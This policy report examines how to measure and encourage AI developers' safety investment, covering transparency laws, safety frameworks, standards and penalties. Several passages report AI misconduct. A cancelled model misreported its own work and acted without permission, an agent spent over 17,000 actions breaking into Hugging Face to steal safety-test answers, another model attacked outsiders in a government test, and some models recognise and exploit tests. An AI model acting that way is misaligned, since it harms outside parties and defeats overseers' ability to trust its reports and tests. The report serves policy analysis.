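Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to guide its training, began as a safety topic and became a standard way of making chatbots useful. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 papers on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. An analyst who still classes the method as safety research would report a 71-fold increase, while one who now classes it as ordinary engineering would leave out all 1,777 papers, even though the method still affects how safely models behave.

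Paper counts also miss research that companies keep secret, along with most monitoring and security work, which may never lead to a publication.

### Releases delayed or cancelled

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September it scrapped the release because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

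OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model the day before its annual conference for software developers, where it has often launched products. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* calls the cancellation a rare case of a major developer dropping a release for safety reasons.

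OpenAI's main investment in safety in this case was the income it gave up by not selling the model. That income would not appear anywhere, because companies don't record income from products they never sold. The alignment tests might appear as a small item under safety, and the cost of training the model would presumably appear as spending on capability.

One developer might spend $69 million on testing and monitoring, while another spends $29 million and then loses $40 million in sales by delaying its release to fix the problems its tests revealed. Both give up $69 million, but a government that looked only at budgets would conclude that the second developer cared less than half as much about safety.

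Delays during training are just as hard to see. OpenAI paused part of the training of its Astra model for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Xataka reports. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

A government could ask companies to report such decisions, but it would struggle to put a value on them. It would have to guess what the model would have earned before a successor replaced it, and decide how much of that loss to attribute to safety. Customers dislike an agent that misreports its own work, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have sold badly or damaged OpenAI's reputation. A company could also announce that it had cancelled a dangerous model that it never meant to sell.

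### Why a higher figure can mislead

When a government rewards companies for safety spending, they have a reason to call more of their work safety. The developer in the example probably has teams that fix bugs, filter spam and reduce wrong answers. If those teams cost $161 million, the developer can count their cost as safety spending and report a total of $230 million, the amount that is best for society, while its chance of a serious accident stays at 5%.

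A company could overstate its investment in reliability without lying. A chatbot that gives fewer wrong answers is more reliable, so some work on improving chatbots does belong in the count. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, warns that companies can misclassify work without deliberate deception. Managers will tend to put a borderline project in whichever category makes the company look better.

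Some research improves both safety and capability, so no accounting rule can cleanly separate spending on the two. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up whenever it meets an obstacle. Engineers who work on that balance make the model both easier to control and more useful.

A company's reported safety investment can vary a great deal depending on how it counts research that improves both safety and capability. Suppose 6% of a company's research computing serves only safety and another 10% serves both purposes. The company can truthfully report 6% or 16%. Dean and Larsen would count anything that improves capability at all as capability work, even if it also improves safety. This rule suits their purpose of checking whether companies are slowing down, because it leaves little room to hide capability research. But it is too strict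 as a measure of safety investment. A company under pressure to raise its safety share would have a reason to avoid research that improves both, even where that research reduces risk the most.

More spending can also fail to reduce risk. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) says that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. Suppose this makes each dollar in the example half as effective, so that the chance of an accident is 0.10 · e^(−x/200). Spending $69 million then reduces the risk only to 7.1%, and the developer has to spend $139 million to get back to 5%. A government that tracked only spending would see it double and might conclude that the risk had fallen, when it was still 5%.

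High spending on reliability and control can be a sign that a developer's models are dangerous. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after its agents had attacked other organisations, so the extra cost partly reflects how badly its models had behaved. Anthropic's draft prospectus says the returns on its safety investments are unclear.

### What a reporting rule would have to define

A usable rule would have to settle the questions that make today's figures hard to compare.

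| What the rule must define | What goes wrong without it | One possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Companies relabel ordinary product work | List the types of work that count, and have companies describe their projects |
| Work with two purposes | The same company can report 6% or 16% | Report it separately, as neither safety nor capability |
| The total that a share refers to | Readers compare 6% of research computing with 20% of monitored work | Give the company's total computing power, and show research, monitoring and customer service separately |
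| The period | A company reports an unusual week | Cover the whole year in regular reports |
| Staff time | Part-time safety work disappears, or one person counts twice | Count hours by project and convert them to full-time staff |
| Delayed and cancelled releases | The cost appears in no budget | Report the date, the length of the delay and the test that the model failed |

Companies would also need a common unit for computing power, because an hour on a new chip does far more work than an hour on an old one. Dean and Larsen suggest converting everything to hours on one standard chip and publishing the conversion rates. Under their proposal, companies would report every two weeks, estimate their error rate, and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, weighted toward larger ones. An outside auditor would check the results.

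The rule would also need penalties for false reports. Dean and Larsen would first put the figures in the safety frameworks that developers publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. They would later move the figures into financial statements or another channel where misreporting has serious legal consequences. They expect executives who face such consequences to check their company's numbers more carefully.

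Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic auditing method, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has cut capability research that takes most of its computing power. It is much less useful for checking safety research, because all of Anthropic's safety research used about 6% of its research computing power.

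Anthropic has said it will publish its measurements regularly, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor them from inside the company. But it chose its own definitions, and AI companies have no standard method for producing comparable numbers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, and OpenAI has promised regular reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. Those reports could help a government judge whether safety work is succeeding, but they don't measure how much OpenAI invests in it.

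It is unclear whether any government publishes a national figure for safety investment. Official comparisons tend to cover institutions and rules. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assesses 24 countries' readiness for the risks of advanced AI. Its definition of readiness includes laws, standards, evaluation and incident reporting, but doesn't mention spending.

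## Transparency requirements

A transparency law can raise safety spending only through the way people react to what developers publish. The developer in the example would spend more than $69 million because of such a law only if all of the following happened:

1. The developer publishes accurate information about its safety work. It might instead publish vague promises, leave out bad results, or avoid running tests that could produce them.
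2. Somebody reads the information and understands it. A long technical report may have few readers, and those few may be unable to judge whether the tests were any good.
3. That reader acts. A customer can buy elsewhere, an insurer can charge more, an investor can sell, an employee can complain, a regulator can investigate, and a journalist can write a story. But the customer may have no better supplier, and the regulator may have no power to act.
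4. The developer expects this reaction and spends money beforehand to avoid it. If it expects a mild or late reaction, or if a better-written report would satisfy readers just as well, it has no reason to spend more on safety.

### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first US law of this kind, took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) then recommended a "trust but verify" approach, which SB 53 follows.

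SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, use outside evaluators, protect their models from theft, and manage the dangers of using models inside the company. With each new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and the results. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping human control.

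New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, bringing it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The wording differs slightly, since California requires companies to describe how they "approach" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires them to describe "in detail" how they handle it. New York's law also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to administer it, funded by large developers.

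The European Union's AI Act applies to more companies. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to give downstream firms documentation of what a model can and cannot do. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. They can show compliance by following the EU's Code of Practice, which includes a safety framework, but most of what they write goes to the European Commission's AI Office rather than the public.

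| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power that triggers the main duties | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| What the public sees | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same | Summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where these help to reduce a risk |
| What only officials see | Incident reports, and assessments of risks from internal use | The same | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
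| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| When a company changes its framework | Publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days | The same | Sends it to the AI Office within five business days, with a list of changes |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |

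Most disclosures under the two state laws concern misuse and loss of control. A hospital that wants to know how often an AI assistant gets children's doses wrong will learn little from a report on catastrophic risk. The EU's documentation duty is more useful here because the firm that sells the assistant at least receives a description of the underlying model's limits.

Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests because a detailed report could show attackers what to try. As a result, officials are the only outside readers, and customers and journalists can't react to them. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, will give legislators anonymous totals once a year, starting on 1 January 2027.

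The state fines are too small to change much by themselves. In the example, the developer would have to spend another $161 million to reach the best level for society, while California's largest fine for one violation is $1 million. The EU can fine a company with $10 billion in worldwide sales up to $300 million, and the Commission has been able to impose such fines since August 2026, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Both states' penalties for missing reports cover only developers with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller frontier developer has to report an incident but risks no such penalty if it doesn't.

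Employees can see what a published report leaves out. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for telling the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way regardless. However, this protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a falsified test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments to the bill narrowed the group it protects.

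### An alleged breach and an incident outside the rules

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them.

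OpenAI denied any breach. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work alone for long periods, and that it believed this one couldn't. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its framework's wording ambiguous and acknowledged that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy. California's Attorney General, who alone can sue for penalties under the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

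The first half of the process worked well in this case. OpenAI published its framework and results, and an outside group understood them well enough to object within about a week. But SB 53 penalises companies for breaking frameworks that they write themselves, so vague promises carry less legal risk than precise ones. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that, since the law passed, the Attorney General has announced plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators. These hires should help the state judge technical disputes, but they won't make ambiguous promises clearer.

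A different weakness is that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to disclose its agent's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. The agent spent several days and more than 17,000 actions breaking into the company to steal the answers to a safety test, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

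The legal definition of a "critical safety incident" covers deaths and injuries, harm on a catastrophic scale, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent can break into another company's systems without doing any of these things. AISI's test in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders would probably not have met the definition either, since AISI found no resulting harm.

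In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed that developers monitor such models for behavior that could get past a third party's security and expose confidential information. OpenAI had opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed and supported SB 53 only after he signed it.

### What developers promise, and how the promises change

The safety frameworks commit companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

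All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Seven scored zero on internal audits, and most described their measures against loss of control as research still to be done. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, which makes it hard to predict what a company will do or to show later that it broke a commitment.

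AI companies have had much less time to develop these practices than airlines or nuclear operators, so low scores against that standard are unsurprising. But a company that copied the best practice any of its rivals had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The scores measure written commitments, not spending or conduct, and a company might do less than it promises or far more.

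Companies also revise their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 revisions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for instance, a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, or how binding it is. Zhu then checked whether someone who read only the company's own explanation of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

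Companies had explained eight of the 12 revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and under Zhu's strict standard the companies failed to identify 64% of them in their explanations. For about half of these, the company had mentioned the general kind of change but not its substance. A lenient standard that accepts such mentions reduces the share to 30%. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerated research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It removed the doubling example while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

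Of the material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 entirely new commitments, and when those are counted, just under half of all changes were weakenings. Companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings.

A Claude system first classified all 710 commitments, including those of its own developer, Anthropic. Zhu then reviewed 244 of them individually, spot-checked others, and later re-examined 249 on which repeat runs had disagreed. No other person coded the documents independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments, their coding closely matched Zhu's on whether a change was material, but much less so on whether the company had properly announced it. Their strict figures for that sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%. The exact percentages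 are therefore uncertain, but all three sets of coding showed the same pattern.

Companies don't have to identify each changed promise in either the justification California requires or the list of changes the EU requires. They can explain why they made their procedures more flexible without saying which ones they changed. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthened or weakened the promise. A marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information and take almost no effort to produce. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. The share of unidentified changes was 60% in the three revisions before California's SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law, but they give no sign that requiring companies to justify changes has made those changes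 easier to see.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, is a broader measure that scores companies on how much they disclose about their data, computing power, models and the effects of their products. The average score also fell before the state laws began, from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in December 2025. The researchers had added new companies and harder questions, so the drop overstates how much any one company's disclosure changed.

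### What disclosure did in other industries

In 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene letter grade in the window. This looked like an ideal test of disclosure, because customers could read the grade in a second and easily go to another restaurant. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) found that inspection scores rose, customers paid more attention to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%. The study became a standard example of effective disclosure.

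Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the effect of restaurant hygiene grades in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, using more complete records. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness was bound to fall afterwards. It fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading, and the apparent health benefit disappeared under this analysis. Inspection scores did rise, but this may be because inspectors were more generous with borderline kitchens when they knew the grade would be displayed in the window.

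Since 1987, US factories have had to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the share prices of polluting companies fell when the first figures came out. Reported releases then dropped by nearly half in about a decade.

Pollution probably did fall, but by less than the inventory suggests. *What Do We Really Know?* (Bennear 2008) estimated that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts might have come from plants that fell below the reporting threshold and stopped filing. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton 2006) compared companies' figures with readings from government air monitors and found that the air had not always improved as much as the companies reported. Most claims in an AI company's safety report can't be checked this way because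 there is no equivalent of an air monitor for them.

American food labels show how inaccurate self-reporting can be when officials don't check it. According to Shen and colleagues, the Food and Drug Administration sampled products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random checks, and it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

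In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that doctors and hospitals shifted the operation toward healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up worse off. The published rates were adjusted for how ill patients were, but surgeons knew of risks that the adjustment missed, so they could still improve their figures by choosing healthier patients.

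*Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013), a later study, found a better effect in Pennsylvania. It separated surgeons' wish to attract patients from their reaction to learning how they compared with their peers. The reaction to peer comparison had about four times as large an effect. Published comparisons might improve AI safety in the same way, by showing engineers who take pride in their work that another company does it better.

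AI developers have more freedom than surgeons to choose what they are measured on. SB 53 requires them to summarise the assessments they carry out under their own frameworks, so a company that fears an embarrassing result can promise fewer or easier tests. In all of these industries, the published figures improved more reliably than what they were supposed to measure.

### What disclosure does in the example

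Suppose that a transparency law lets customers see which safety measures the developer in the example has skipped. More of them leave after an accident, and the developer's own loss doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion. In millions of dollars, its total expected cost is now:

x + 4,000 · p(x) = x + 400 · e^(−x/100)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 4 · e^(−x/100) = 0, so x = 100 · ln 4. The developer spends about $139 million, and the chance of an accident falls from 5% to 2.5%.

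The customers who leave can buy from a competitor, so an accident still costs society $10 billion. The total cost to society falls from $569 million to $389 million, while the lowest possible total is $330 million. Disclosure closes less than half of the spending gap but achieves about three-quarters of the possible benefit, because the first extra dollars remove the most risk. As before, the numbers are illustrative, and no study shows that disclosure would double a developer's loss.

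The result depends on whether readers can tell a good report from a bad one. If they can't, careless developers lose no more customers than careful ones, and the law has no effect on spending. The table covers the cases in between by multiplying the extra $2 billion loss by the chance that readers recognise weak safety work.

| Chance that readers recognise weak safety work | Developer's expected loss if an accident happens ($ billion) | Safety spending ($ million) | Chance of accident |
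|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0 | 139 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 110 | 3.3% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 79 | 4.5% |
| 0% | 2.0 | 69 | 5% |

Disclosure can also reduce spending on safety. A developer that tests thoroughly will find more faults, and readers may compare fault counts without considering how thoroughly each company tested. If every dollar of safety work then costs the developer fifty cents in lost sales, and its stake is still $2 billion, its safety spending falls to about $29 million, as it did with a close rival.

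Comparable results would reduce this problem, just as accuracy scores helped participants avoid bad systems in the experiment by Erlei and colleagues. But SB 53 doesn't require companies to use a common test, and each company sets its own thresholds.

### Evidence for later laws, or paperwork

Supporters of SB 53 often defend it for reasons that have little to do with customers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, presents the law mainly as a way to gather evidence. Regulating AI early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, companies, which have most of the technical knowledge, choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Officials check that evidence and use it to write better rules later.

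Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for future regulation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right first step for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. On this view, the law can succeed even if no customer reads a developer's safety framework and safety spending doesn't rise at first.

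New York and Illinois later adopted laws similar to SB 53, and the Illinois law adds yearly outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that, a year after SB 53, California passed two laws that set rules for independent AI auditors. SB 53 also requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. But it's hard to attribute these steps to evidence that SB 53 produced. The attack on Hugging Face revealed a gap in the law, and legislators know about the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

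Critics think disclosure laws mostly produce paperwork. Shen and colleagues make this case about laws on training data, such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post a summary of the data they used. The law names no agency to enforce it and sets no standard format. Penalties would probably come from a general consumer law, at up to $2,500 per violation. Disclosing more may also expose a company to copyright lawsuits, so saying little and risking the fine may be safer. Shen and colleagues add that enforcing such rules can draw officials away from more harmful conduct. SB 53 names an enforcer and sets larger penalties, but it also lacks a standard format.

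The cost of writing the reports is a weak objection to transparency requirements. In the example, once the developer is spending $69 million on safety, one more dollar saves society about $5 in expected losses, for a net gain of $4. Reports that cost $5 million to write would therefore pay for themselves if they led to about $1.25 million of extra safety work. The objection is much stronger if the reports lead to no extra safety work, or if they reward developers for testing less.

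The case for gathering evidence depends on whether officials can check what companies tell them. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services receive and review reports but gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company's records, so the office can't repeat the tests a developer says its model passed.

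## Technical standards and independent audits

A technical standard is a written specification of adequate testing, monitoring or control, usually written by a committee of experts. Outsiders need a description like this to check a developer's safety work, and in an audit they check whether the developer has met the standard.

Even a voluntary standard can raise spending on safety. If a seller can show that its AI drug-dosing assistant passed a recognised test of dosing for children with kidney disease, a hospital has a reason to pay more for it than for a rival product whose seller only promises that it is safe. A standard also helps managers budget, because they can estimate the cost of running a fixed set of tests before each release, but not the cost of an open-ended goal such as "make the agent safe".

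Developers also save money by working out good practice together. Suppose it costs $20 million (an invented figure) to devise a sound test of whether an agent respects other people's systems. A joint committee could devise the test once for ten developers, whereas ten developers working separately would spend $200 million or, more likely, each wait for a rival to do it.

A standard becomes a minimum when a law or contract requires it. A bank can refuse to buy from suppliers that aren't certified, and a government can ban the sale of products that don't meet the standard.

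### Rules about the process and rules about the result

A process standard covers how a firm manages risk. It might require the seller of an AI prescribing assistant for hospitals to list the kinds of patients for whom the assistant could fail, test it on each, and name someone to sign off on the results. A performance standard covers what the system must achieve, such as no more than one dangerous dose in 10,000 prescriptions for children. A seller could meet the process standard and still sell an assistant that fails the performance standard.

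Most AI standards are process standards, which cover how a company manages its AI work. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, published in December 2023. It requires a company to have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Independent certifiers check companies against it. The standard sets no maximum error rate and no limit on what an agent may do, so a certificate doesn't measure how a model will behave. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, and 18 months later its Mythos 5 model attacked outsiders in AISI's exercise.

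In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, does most of this work. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary and also concerns process, grouping a company's tasks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. The centre tests models, and some of its results come close to what a performance standard would need. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on the most secure model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks as agents built on leading US models.

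The centre's future role is still undecided. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a section on the centre and a part on independent verification. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reports that federal agencies have produced new standards and model evaluations in response to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

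Performance standards are rare mainly because AI performance is hard to measure. A tester needs about 30,000 realistic cases without a dangerous dose to be 95% confident that an assistant gives one less than once in 10,000 prescriptions. That is expensive but possible. For an agent that might attack strangers, even a long series of tests without an attack is weaker evidence, because the agent may behave better when it detects a test. No known test could establish that the developer in the running example has a 1% rather than a 5% chance of a serious accident.

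Adam Leon Smith, who has followed the European drafting closely, points out that EU officials asked for standards in areas with no existing state of the art. A general-purpose model also has thousands of uses, and an error rate that is fine for sorting hotel reviews would be intolerable for setting drug doses. A committee can much more easily agree that companies must test for each use than agree on an acceptable error rate for each.

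Some controls are easier to specify than others. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models, as the National Law Review reports. An inspector could test this ability by asking a company to shut down a model.

### How a European standard gets legal force

The EU's AI Act states what "high-risk" systems must achieve in general terms, and leaves the detail to harmonised standards. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product such as a medical device. A harmonised standard acquires legal force in four steps:

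1. The European Commission asks for it. It made its request for AI standards in May 2023, and the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC accepted.
2. A joint committee of the two organisations, called JTC 21, writes drafts and puts them out for public consultation.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard. The Commission then reviews whether it accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
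4. If it does, the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Systems built to the standard then enjoy a "presumption of conformity", a term that the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* also uses. Authorities assume that such a system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

Companies can prove that they comply without following the standard. But they then have to develop their own proof, with no assurance that the authorities will accept it, so most will probably follow the standard.

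Drafting the standards has taken much longer than the Commission planned. The first deadline was April 2025, and a second request moved it to August 2026, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC aimed for the last quarter of 2026 and decided to have a small group of experts finish the six most delayed drafts, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). In January 2026, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reported that several standards might not arrive until April 2027 and that the Commission was drafting interim guidelines in case they were late.

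The delay is partly due to the size of the job. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes JTC 21 as one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. The committee works by consensus, and Smith reports heated disputes among its hundreds of experts over working methods and who may take part.

EU negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the AI Act, and the European Parliament adopted the deal in June. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) gives the late standards as a main reason, along with member states' delays in naming enforcement authorities.

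| Type of high-risk system | Original start of the rules | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay also affects which systems have to comply. Soares (2026) explains in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that a system on the market before its start date is exempt unless its maker later changes it significantly. Systems for public authorities are the exception and have to comply from 31 December 2030. The hospital's drug-dose assistant would probably count as a medical device. A firm that launched it in July 2028 could avoid the rules for years, but would have to comply if it spent two more months testing first. After an early launch, the firm would also have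 a reason to avoid major improvements, because they might count as a significant change.

Critics who want less regulation also dislike the delay. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU only gave itself more time without fixing them.

### Which company has to meet the minimum

The EU's high-risk rules apply mainly to the firm that sells the finished system, which may have built it on another company's model. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a minimum safety standard that applies only to such downstream firms can make products less safe.

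In the simplest version, an upstream provider brings a product to safety level β₀, and a downstream firm then raises it to β₁. Safer products earn more, so revenue is r · β₁. The two companies agree beforehand that the provider gets a share δ of the revenue and the firm gets the rest. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds:

Provider's profit = δ · r · β₁ − c₀ · β₀²

Firm's profit = (1 − δ) · r · β₁ − c₁ · (β₁ − β₀)²

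If r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each company adds safety until one more unit would cost it as much as that unit brings in, which happens at ¼. The product then has a safety level of ½, and each company makes a profit of ½ · ½ − (¼)² = 3/16, or about 0.19.

Now suppose the government requires only the downstream firm to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49, just below its current level of 0.50. The provider can then stop working on safety and leave everything to the firm. Building all 0.49 units costs the firm 0.240 and earns it 0.245, so it complies and makes a small profit. The provider earns 0.245 for doing nothing, more than the 0.19 it earned before. The product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

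The loss can be much larger. With an equal split, every minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by almost a quarter. A lower minimum changes nothing, because the provider then earns more by continuing to invest. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum reduces safety under any split that gives both companies a share of the revenue. Renegotiating the split after the government announces the rule doesn't solve the problem. In their example, the product still ends up at 0.49, and the provider takes about 88% of the revenue.

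Minimums for both companies can have the opposite effect. Suppose the provider has to reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1. Each company adds half a unit of safety at a cost of ¼ and earns ½, for a profit of ¼. Safety doubles, and both companies profit more than they did without regulation.

The provider and the firm couldn't have reached this result by a promise alone. Once the provider had done its half, the firm would profit most by adding only ¼, earning 0.31 and leaving the provider with 0.125. A provider that foresees this won't do the extra work. A legal minimum prevents the firm from adding so little, which may be another reason some companies ask for regulation.

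In Tsoy's model of travel agencies and their chatbot provider, by contrast, a minimum requirement for the agencies has no effect if it is below what they already do, and a higher one never reduces the provider's investment. The two models differ in several assumptions.

| | Laufer and colleagues | Tsoy |
|---|---|---|
| When the companies settle the payment | Before the provider does its safety work | After it |
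| Cost of safety work | Rises ever faster as a company adds more | The same for each extra piece of data |
| What safety brings | More revenue, in proportion | Fewer costly accidents, with diminishing returns |
| Downstream firms | One in the main proofs | Several, in competition with one another |

Tsoy attributes the backfiring to the simplified cost curve and to the lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. The timing of the payment seems especially important. The provider can leave work to the firm without losing income if its share is already fixed, but if the two sides bargain later, the firm will pay less for a model that leaves it with more to do.

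A firm that signs a revenue-sharing contract for a model still in development is in the first position, while one that buys access to a finished model is closer to the second. A government can't easily know which kind of contract is typical, but it can reduce the danger by setting minimums at both levels. In Tsoy's model, a minimum for the provider doesn't lower the total safety of the product either, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Both models assume that companies obey the rules, but whether they do depends on the penalty for breaking them.

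### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a law requires the developer in the running example to spend $230 million on safety, the best amount for society. Complying raises the developer's spending by $161 million but reduces its expected losses by only $80 million, so complying costs about $81 million more than ignoring the law.

The law works only if the expected penalty exceeds that difference. If the government catches a share q of violations and fines the developer F million dollars each time, then q · F has to exceed 81. If it catches half of violations, the fine has to exceed about $162 million. Lower minimums can be enforced with much smaller fines. These numbers are illustrative.

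| Required spending ($ million) | Chance of accident | Extra cost to the developer of complying ($ million) | Fine needed if half of violations are caught ($ million) | Total cost to society if the developer complies ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 4.3% | 1 | 2 | 516 |
| 100 | 3.7% | 4 | 9 | 468 |
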